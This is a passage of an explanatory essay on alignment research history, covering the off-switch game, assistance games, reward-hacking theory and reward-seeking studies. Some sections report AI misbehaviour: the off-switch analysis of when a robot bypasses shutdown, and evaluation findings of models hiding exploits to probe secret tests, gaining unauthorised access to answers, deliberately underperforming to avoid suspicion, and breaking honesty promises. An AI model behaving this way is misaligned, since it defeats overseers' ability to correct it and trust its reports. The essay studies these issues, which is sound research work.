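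Games between two players with private information are generally among the hardest planning problems in computer science. CIRL is easier because the human's knowledge of $\theta$ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved that a single planner can solve it as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state and has to act on probabilities. But at each step this planner has to consider every rule for what the human would do under each possible $\theta$, and with four human actions and ten values of $\theta$ there are already $4^{10}$, or about a million, such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and no longer had to assume a perfectly rational human. They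 solved larger problems, though these were still small by the standards of real tasks.

The idea had a precursor at Oregon State. In 2014, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who both later advised Alex Turner, published with colleagues a model in which an assistant helps someone whose goal it cannot see. They treated the person as part of the environment, so the person had no reason to teach the assistant.

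### The off-switch game

The best-known result of this work concerns shutdown. Turner's theorem suggests that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot would still avoid it if the robot were unsure of its reward.

The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or defer by announcing the plan and leaving the human free to press the off switch.

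Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. If the human never makes a mistake, deferring to the human yields $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, because the human lets the good plan through and stops the bad one. The robot therefore gains 4 points on average by leaving the switch alone, even without a rule requiring it to obey.

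If the human makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, a good plan survives with probability $1-e$ and a bad one slips through with probability $e$. Deferring then yields

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e,$$

which beats acting as long as $e$ is below 0.4. That threshold is the probability that the plan is bad, and this is no coincidence. When the stakes are equal on both sides and the robot leans towards acting, it should defer exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 percent sure of its plan will defer only to someone who errs less than one time in twenty.

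If the human never makes mistakes, the result holds whatever the robot believes about the plan's value $U$. Deferring yields the average of $\max(U, 0)$, which is never lower than the larger of 0 and the average of $U$. This applies an old result from decision theory, that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker. Once the robot is certain of $U$, however, any chance of human error is a reason to bypass the off switch. Sometimes bypassing it is right. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

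A robot that exaggerates its uncertainty is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose among, so designers shouldn't simply make it as uncertain as possible. The game also assumes that the robot can get information only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out whether the plan is good and then decide for itself.

A more basic limit is that the game starts with a robot that already aims to maximise the human's utility. It describes what such a robot would do under uncertainty, but not how to build one. Turner's later argument about reward applies here too, because training a system in the game does not guarantee that it will have that aim.

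Other researchers have continued to study human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulated the problem for a robot that cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only boundedly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for the robot to leave the switch working in that setting, though it may not be enough.

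### A thesis on principals and agents

In his thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) made these results part of a broader argument. Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Employees have their own desires, so employers must design wages and contracts that make good work worthwhile. A machine starts with no such desires. He argues that misalignment arises because the principal cannot write down everything that matters.

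One chapter gives general conditions under which an incomplete objective does serious damage. Suppose a person cares about several things with diminishing returns, these things compete for the same resources, and the robot's objective leaves some of them out. The robot will keep moving resources from the omitted things to the listed ones, and for any fixed objective of this kind the person's losses can become arbitrarily large. In Hadfield-Menell's running example, a coffee robot told to optimise for taste, cost and caffeine starts buying beans on a black market from growers who wreck the environment. He considered two remedies, continually updating the objective and penalising impact in general. He had already worked on the second with Turner, as a co-author of the 2019 paper on AUP.

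Another remedy, inverse reward design, treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer meant, given the environment they had in mind. If the designer tested the coffee robot only with legal suppliers, the reward function is weak evidence of what they would want with illegal ones, so the robot should be wary of them.

The thesis appeared a year after GPT-3. Its final chapter proposes scaling the algorithms up to complex robotics and extending the theory to home assistants, content recommendation and AI regulation. Hadfield-Menell went on to MIT. A short Boston University profile, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, describes him as an associate professor there whose group's work includes interpreting the internals of modern AI systems and studying learning from human feedback.

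### Chan's bandit

CIRL assumes that people know their own reward function, but most people cannot tell whether they like durian until they have tried it. In June 2017 Chan, then an undergraduate, began an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Hadfield-Menell suggested that he study a robot helping someone who is still finding out what they like.

Chan wrote down a first version of the model in less than a week, but solving it was harder. In CIRL the robot needs a probability for each possible $\theta$, whereas in the new problem it had to track what the human currently believed about $\theta$, so it needed probabilities over the human's probabilities. The standard POMDP methods of the time could not handle this, so Chan trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, with an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

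Reviewers at a leading machine learning conference rejected the paper in April 2018. They thought the experiments were too narrow for such a general framework and could not see what to take away from the paper. Chan started a doctorate at Berkeley, cut the project down to its simplest setting, added theorems and submitted the new version to a smaller conference on human–robot interaction. He put it online in January 2019, 19 months after the internship began and a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

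The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each arm pays out at its own unknown rate, and a player has to balance trying new arms against pulling the best one found so far. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version in which the human asks for an arm and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The human sees the payout, but the robot sees only what the human asks for next.

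If the human already knows how rewarding each arm is and asks for the best one most often, the robot can simply pull whichever arm the human has requested most. The total reward it loses through mistakes then stays finite however long the game lasts.

That strategy can fail badly with a human who is still learning. Suppose someone tries durian once, gets a bad one and orders apples from then on. The robot counts the orders, concludes that the person prefers apples and serves apples forever, even if durian would have become their favourite. Chan and his colleagues proved that this can happen with a human who always asks for the dish with the best average so far. A robot that allows for learning can avoid this by occasionally serving each dish whatever the human orders, less and less often over time. As long as the human most often asks for the dish with the best average so far, the pair will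 eventually settle on the best one.

They also proved that a worse learner can be easier to help. Under a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, the human asks for the same arm again after a payout and for a different, random arm otherwise. Someone who plays this way alone never stops making mistakes. But each request reveals whether the last pull paid out, so the robot effectively sees every reward and can play as well as the best possible solo player. More generally, they showed that the robot can reliably find the best arm only if the human's requests carry enough information about it. With four arms, the robot needs at least 0.8 bits to be right 90 percent of the time.

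The experiments used four arms, 50 rounds and simple programs in place of humans. The table shows how much reward the robot added or removed over the 50 rounds, depending on what it assumed about the human during training.

| Simulated human | Robot assumed the right way of learning | Robot assumed the human already knew the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
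| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper-credible limit (favours arms that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that made the right assumption about the human helped every player except the near-optimal one, who did slightly worse, a loss Chan and colleagues attributed to imperfect training. Most IRL assumes that people know what they want, apart from some noise, and a robot that assumed this did harm in four cases out of five. A wrong theory of how the human learned could also do harm, but a robot trained with the first human in the table helped all four weaker learners, so the theory did not always have to be exact.

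### Chan's verdict, seven years later

Chan reviewed the paper in 2026, after publishing research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thought hardly anyone in AI safety had built on it, which seems right, with small exceptions. Hadfield-Menell used the bandit in his thesis to show that a robot and a human who expect different codes can do as badly as possible. If the human switches after a win and the robot expects the opposite, every signal misleads the robot. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extended the model to people who dislike risk.

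Chan thought the paper had mainly benefited him. It probably helped him get into graduate school, and by working on it he learned how to make PPO work, prove things about bandits and present research. He still liked its central idea, that it matters how people fall short of knowing what they want. But he thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting, and would have given up most of the theorems for one application to real human data. He had also avoided working out how to build his idea into a practical algorithm by leaving everything to the neural network.

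He said assistance games as a whole were neglected because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and because the theory did not lead to much. By 2022, RLHF had become standard instead, although it has no human acting alongside the AI and does not represent people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

The practical reason was correct for years. Before 2025, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals, often in small gridworlds where the human wanted to collect lemons or gemstones.

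### AssistanceZero

In 2025 a Berkeley group that included Russell and Anca Dragan, who co-chaired Hadfield-Menell's thesis committee, solved a much larger assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets the game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human wants to build a particular house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The assistant can also place and break blocks but cannot see the plan. Each correct action by either player earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions.

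They first tried PPO with a recurrent network, the combination Chan had used in 2017, but it did not help at all. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong and lost it a point, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several adjusted versions built 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by simulating many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero is given the rules and the winning conditions, but an assistant isn't told what its partner will do next or which house the partner wants, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict both. For each cell, the network estimates the probability of every type of block, and it updates these estimates as the human acts. The search then uses the predictions to plan.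 With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's own building actions from about 200 to 158. The pair also completed more of the house than the simulated human did alone.

The researchers needed a realistic model of a human for the assistant to practise with, a problem Chan had also faced. Models that assumed people build as efficiently as possible predicted real players poorly. After three minutes, these models had finished about 80 percent of a house, while real players had finished 25 percent. Models that only imitated recorded play were too slow, because small errors accumulated. The researchers got the best results by combining imitation with some planning, using only 18 recorded sessions from five people.

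They compared the resulting assistant with two trained more like commercial products. One predicted the human's next action and took it when confident, as a code autocompleter does. The other added supervised fine-tuning, usually the step before RLHF, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good assistance. The last column of the table shows how real participants rated the help they received while building the same house several times, with the assistants in random order.

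| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated human | Share of the house the assistant built | Participants' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it would break others in the same row.

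These results contradict the claim that assistance games are hopeless in complicated settings. They are weaker evidence that assistance games are better than RLHF, because the comparison did not include an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explained that RLHF relies on people comparing single responses, and nobody can say whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. The fine-tuned assistant was also a fairly weak baseline, since only nine of the recorded sessions included an expert helper for it to imitate.

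### From Minecraft to language models

AssistanceZero contains no language model, but Laidlaw and his colleagues ended by proposing an assistance game that would use language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less from fooling the user, because the reward would not depend on the user's opinion, but it might still gain from fooling the judge.

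*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training assistants with RL in conversations with a simulated user. A language model extracts what the user wanted from each of many real chats. The simulator is given that intent, while the assistant sees only the conversation. This design closely resembles the 2025 proposal, but people who train chatbots could easily have arrived at it without any game theory.

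Two other groups built on the formalism openly. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern LLM agents, and attributed this to the assumption that a person has one fixed goal from a known list. A user may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and only later mention that it must be dairy-free. Their version represents possible goals as a changing set of sentences. A language model proposes new ones, drops those that no longer fit and estimates which are most likely. Across shopping, household robotics and coding tasks, their agents matched users' intentions better than agents that did not track goals explicitly.

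Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the newer paper, which gives Chan's paper at least a personal link to current work. The question has changed a little. In Chan's bandit model, people gradually discover their fixed tastes, while in the newer model their goals develop during the conversation.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues in Singapore and Oxford used an assistance game to decide when an LLM assistant should ask a clarifying question. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list possible meanings of a request and weigh them. For a possible question, REVOIR then simulates the likely answers and estimates how much better the assistant could act after hearing them. The assistant asks the question if that gain outweighs the burden on the user.

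This is nearly the calculation in the off-switch game, where consulting a faultless human raised the expected value from 2 to 6, so asking would be worthwhile as long as it reduced that value by less than 4. On a test of household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often went ahead without asking. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

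That result counts against Chan's conceptual reason, because the formalism led to a rule that works on language models and that their general reasoning ability had not supplied. His practical reason holds up better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues noted that existing algorithms for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero's, cannot handle conversation in natural language, and their own method looks only one step ahead. Ma and colleagues did not claim that their method finds the best policy. Language model researchers have adopted the assistance game as a description of the problem but replaced the exact solutions with a language model's estimates.

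So assistance games count as revived, though on a small scale. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, lists them as an agenda with several recent papers. None of the work above shows that the developer of a leading model trains it this way. Some researchers would rather not have the assistant guess a person's goals at all. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which Dragan co-wrote, the assistant writes only the predictable parts of a text or program and leaves the real choices to the person, whatever their goal.

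Language models, which had pushed assistance games aside, also made much of the revival possible. In 2017 a researcher had to write every possible goal as a number and every human as a short program. A language model can state goals in words and simulate the human. But most of the new experiments rely on simulated users, and the Minecraft work showed how much a plausible simulation can differ from real players. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* also identifies the gap between simulated and real users as a source of error. If real people are less sure of what they want than the models that imitate them, assistants could repeat the mistake of the robot that kept serving apples.

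## The theory of reward learning at Oxford: Joar Skalse's decision to stay with reinforcement learning

Turner left RL theory for language models within a year of finishing his doctorate. Joar Skalse, at Oxford, kept working on RL theory through the same period and in 2025 submitted a thesis on inferring reward functions in MDPs. He later co-founded a start-up. According to the King's College London page *Joar Skalse*, he now does postdoctoral research there on technical AI safety.

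By 2021, Skalse was working with his supervisor, Alessandro Abate, and had funding from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. He may have begun after GPT-3 appeared, but the project counts as pre-LLM because it continued work on inverse RL that dates from 1998. His thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists five main papers. Two of them, one on reward hacking and one on the ambiguity of learned rewards, were public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The third, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), came out that December and won an Outstanding Paper award at AAAI, a large AI conference. The other two came out in 2023 and 2024.

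Skalse had written three related papers, which would give any student an ordinary reason to carry on. The reason he gave in 2025 was about AI, and it depends on what he had proved.

### Hackable rewards

The robot that spilled in order to wipe again was reward hacking: it did well on the written reward and badly on what the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward function with a proxy, the imperfect substitute that the system actually trains on. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, the pair is hackable when the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

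$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such switch exists, the two reward functions are unhackable, and training that raises the proxy cannot lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot must choose between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the attic, and doing nothing. Its owner values a clean kitchen twice as much as a clean attic, but the proxy reward is the same for both.

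| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Always the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Always nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen with probability 0.6, otherwise nothing | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If only the first three policies are available, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy doesn't reflect the difference between the rooms but never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Adding the fourth policy makes the pair hackable, since switching from it to "always the attic" raises the proxy from 0.6 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1.2 to 1.

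This happens because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted and the rewards as weights. If the robot cleans the kitchen with probability $k$ and the attic with probability $a$, the true value is $2k+a$ and the proxy value is $k+a$. For any policy that does all three things some of the time, lowering $k$ by 0.02 and raising $a$ by 0.03 increases the proxy value by 0.01 but reduces the true value by 0.01. A step like this exists whenever the two sets of weights point in different directions.

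Skalse and his colleagues proved that this holds in every finite MDP. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

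More proxies can be unhackable when the list of policies is finite. In the paper's example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that values the rooms equally is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the third.

Skalse and colleagues called their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find the only offending policy. Their example was a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. The definition also ignores the size of the loss, which was only 0.01 in the small step above. They still concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommended using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before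 deployment.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how far data can identify the true reward. Often several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well, so the data only partially identify the reward, and a proxy learned from them may still differ from the true one.

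One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which other researchers described in 1999. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In this example, the table-cleaning robot has $\gamma = 0.9$ and earns one point for every step that ends with a clean table. The clean state has a potential of 10 and the dirty state has a potential of 0.

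| What happens in the step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty table becomes clean | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| Clean table stays clean | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Clean table becomes dirty | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Dirty table stays dirty | 0 | 0 |

Nobody could tell from the robot's behaviour which of these rewards it had, although they look like different instructions, one to keep the table clean and the other to clean it and never spill. From a dirty table, wiping and then waiting earns 10 under both. Alternately wiping and spilling earns $10 - 9 + 8.1 - \dots$, or about 5.3, the same as under the original reward. The designer's mistake in the original example was to reward wiping without a matching penalty for spilling.

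This ambiguity is harmless when training a robot, because both rewards produce the same robot. Skalse and his colleagues generalized this into a test. A source of data is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards it cannot distinguish give the same result for that purpose.

Some ambiguity fails the test when the environment changes. If the cloth misses the stain one time in five, a reward of 1 for a successful wipe and 0 for a miss averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0.75 for a success and 1 for a miss. The two rewards lead to identical behaviour with that cloth. They lead to different behaviour if the robot can instead choose between a cloth that always works and one that never does. If the robot still earns 1 for every step that a clean table stays clean, the second reward makes the working cloth worth $0.75 + 9 = 9.75$ and the useless one worth 10, so the robot will wipe forever with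 the useless cloth.

### Distance between rewards, and wrong models of people

A learned reward function will rarely be exactly right, so it would help to know how wrong it is. Subtracting it from the true reward function is a poor measure. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 greatly changes the numbers without changing the best policy, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour.

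In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) standardise the rewards before comparing them. They first replace each reward with one representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by the kind of redistribution in the cloth example. They then divide each representative by its size, so that scale no longer matters, and measure the distance between the results. In the one-step choice between kitchen and attic, the first operation amounts to subtracting the average.

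| Reward | Kitchen | Attic | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| True, average subtracted | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| True, rescaled | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Proxy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy, average subtracted | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Proxy, rescaled | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.82 |

The straight-line distance between the rescaled rows is about 0.52, on a scale where 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically and 2 means they are exact opposites.

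The main theorems connect this distance $d$ to regret, the true reward lost by switching to a policy that the proxy likes at least as well. For some constant $U$ that depends on the environment,

$$\text{regret} \le U \times (\text{best} - \text{worst true value}) \times d.$$

The worst-case loss also has a matching lower bound, so it is small if and only if the STARC distance is small. Any other measure that gives both an upper and a lower bound agrees with STARC up to constant factors. STARC measures the degree of difference, whereas hackability is a yes-or-no property that usually holds.

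In random MDPs with 32 states, the standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure by Adam Gleave, who also co-wrote the STARC paper. STARC did less well on a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate distances by sampling and got about 0.9 for two rewards whose true distance was 0. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order, but they were too inaccurate for a developer to use as a safety margin.

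Skalse's remaining question was about the assumptions behind inverse RL, which relies on a model of how people turn preferences into actions. Every such model is wrong to some degree. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists earlier attempts to make the models more accurate, including one by Chan, and examines how accurate the models have to be.

The table-cleaning example shows why small errors in $\gamma$ can matter. An algorithm infers the reward of someone who keeps a table clean, assuming that $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the clean state has a potential of 100 instead of 10, the shaping formula gives 91 for cleaning the table, −9 for each step it stays clean, −100 for dirtying it and 0 for leaving it dirty. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, since cleaning the table and then keeping it clean is worth $91 - 81 = 10$. But if the person's $\gamma$ is really 0.92, the same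 plan is worth $91 - 103.5 = -12.5$ under that reward, and the best policy is to leave the table dirty.

An algorithm biased towards small numbers would avoid this reward, so the example is a worst case. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found more generally that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. The following year, in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse wrote that if errors in the inferred reward are out of proportion to errors in the model, "we should probably give up on IRL". Part of his thesis therefore counts against a method that some safety researchers, including those working on assistance games, had based their plans on.

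### The charge that RL is outdated

Skalse defended the project in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay he published in early 2025, when he had nearly finished his doctorate. People sometimes asked him, "Why work on reinforcement learning? Isn't that outdated, compared to LLMs?"

Skalse accepted that developers train language models mainly by imitation, and that they could get similar results without the RL step. But he argued that imitation is limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program trained on human games might become slightly superhuman by combining the best play of many people, but to invent new strategies and completely outclass human players, it needs something like reward maximisation. He thought the same was true in other domains, so he expected reward optimisation to become important again once developers wanted language models to do more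 than automate familiar work.

He also distinguished reinforcement learning as a family of training algorithms from reinforcement learning as the problem of choosing actions over time to increase a reward. His theorems concern the problem, so they do not depend on which algorithm a developer uses. He compared them to game theory, which helps to explain conflicts even when the people involved have never calculated an equilibrium.

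Skalse wanted safety guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions, and did not think experiments alone could provide them for very powerful AI. He wrote that with a little more attention, the field might within one to three years have a mathematical theory of outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right goal. He acknowledged that such a theory would not help with inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt that goal, and that inner alignment might be the larger problem.

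The opposing view is that researchers had good reason to abandon such formalisms. Developers made RLHF work without measuring STARC distances, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. Chan's complaint that the theory of assistance games did not lead to much could apply here too. A developer learns little from a proof that nearly every proxy is hackable, because the proof doesn't show which proxies are dangerous. STARC could show this, but only by comparing a proxy with the true reward function, and people use reward learning because they can't write that function down.

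The hackability theorem also does not strictly cover language models. It requires a set of policies in which at least one can be varied slightly in every direction. A language model has billions of adjustable parameters, but the number of texts it could encounter is vastly larger, so the policies it can represent do not meet this condition. This gap seems minor, because some small adjustment to the parameters will still raise one reward and lower the other unless both rewards call for exactly the same adjustment.

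Turner's objection that reward is not the agent's goal weakens this work less than it weakens his own power-seeking theorem, because hackability is defined by comparing the scores of policies. This requires no assumption about what an agent wants or whether it is optimal.

### What happened next

Skalse's prediction was already partly coming true when he made it, since OpenAI had released o1 in preview about five months earlier. By that autumn, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) was attributing rapid advances in the reasoning of language models largely to RL. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call RL a standard stage of training and say the computing power devoted to it is growing rapidly. This supports Skalse on the importance of reward optimisation, but it is weaker support for the claim that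 nothing else can go beyond human knowledge, because these models also learned from an enormous amount of human text.

Reward hacking came back as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes it as well documented in leading models on coding tasks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

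These cases show models gaming a score, but if Turner is right, a model could do that without having the score as its goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for something more specific, which they call reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

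A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If both copies follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking. Many of the tests used trivial choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The method correctly identified whom each of three test models had been built to please.

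They applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% |
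| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any documents, so the 87 percent figure is not evidence that the documents taught it to lie. The 9 percent figure is more informative, because a belief about the grader was enough to make the model mostly honest. Across 14 coding tests, preference for the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied. Preferences between other authorities changed little. The results cover one training run and mostly programming tasks, and products normally go through safety training as well.

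Two groups have since worked on the mathematics of why such a trait might spread. Soubki and colleagues arrived at the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{change in a trait's average} = \frac{\text{covariance of the trait with reward}}{\text{average reward}}.$$

Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that these pass 60 percent of the time while the others pass 40 percent of the time. The covariance between such reasoning and reward is then 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. If a training step makes each answer more likely in proportion to its reward, the share of answers with such reasoning rises by 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent. The reasoning spreads because it is correlated with passing, even though nobody chose to reward it. On models trained with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the researchers'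 estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a similar framework, which separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that can succeed in many environments, such as figuring out what the grader rewards, over tricks that help with only one kind of programming task. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion about reward-seeking from a toy model.

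### Who uses the theorems

Most of this research does not rely on Skalse's results. Højmark and his colleagues cite the 2022 paper on reward hacking in passing, but their method does not need its theorem. The work on traits does address a question the 2022 paper left for future research, which is how likely training is to reach the policies on which two rewards disagree. The work on traits takes its mathematics from evolutionary biology.

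Theorists do use Skalse's results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls his definition of reward hacking "canonical" and proves that a repaired reward is unhackable under that definition. The proof compares only two policies, the best one for the repaired reward and a reference policy. This restriction avoids the impossibility theorem, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover any other policy.

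*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory to agents that plan inside a learned simulation of their environment. It proves a similar impossibility result, but finds no equivalent of the reassuring theorem about finite lists of policies. It also corrects that theorem, which Skalse and his colleagues had stated for any list with at least two distinguishable policies. With exactly two, a new reward can rank them the same way as the old reward, which makes the rewards equivalent; the opposite way, which makes the two rewards hackable; or equally, which makes the new reward trivial. None of these is the interesting proxy that the theorem guaranteed. The corrected version requires policies that differ in more than one direction.

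So the problem has carried over to language models, but the people using the theorems are mainly other theorists. STARC and the results on inverse RL still seem to have little use in work on language models. That could change, because AISI is asking for theoretical models of why reward modelling fails, including errors on outputs unlike the reward model's training data. A 2024 preprint that Skalse co-wrote, subtitled *Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*, is about this problem.

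## Robust image classifiers: Dan Hendrycks's thesis and a decade of work on adversarial examples

Dan Hendrycks finished his doctorate at Berkeley in spring 2022 with the thesis *Machine Learning Safety*. Only one of its ten papers involves training reinforcement learning agents. Most of the others are about image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories, and how they fail on pictures unlike their training data. Some of this work dealt with adversarial examples, a problem on which researchers had already published thousands of papers with little success. The problem carried over to language models, where it may be even harder. Of the work Hendrycks did during his doctorate, language model developers made the most use of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that has no chapter in the thesis.

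### A cat labelled guacamole

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system fail. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, showed alignment researchers a standard case in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A good classifier recognises a photograph of a tabby cat with 88 percent confidence. After changes to the pixels that a person can hardly see, it is 99 percent confident that the picture shows guacamole.

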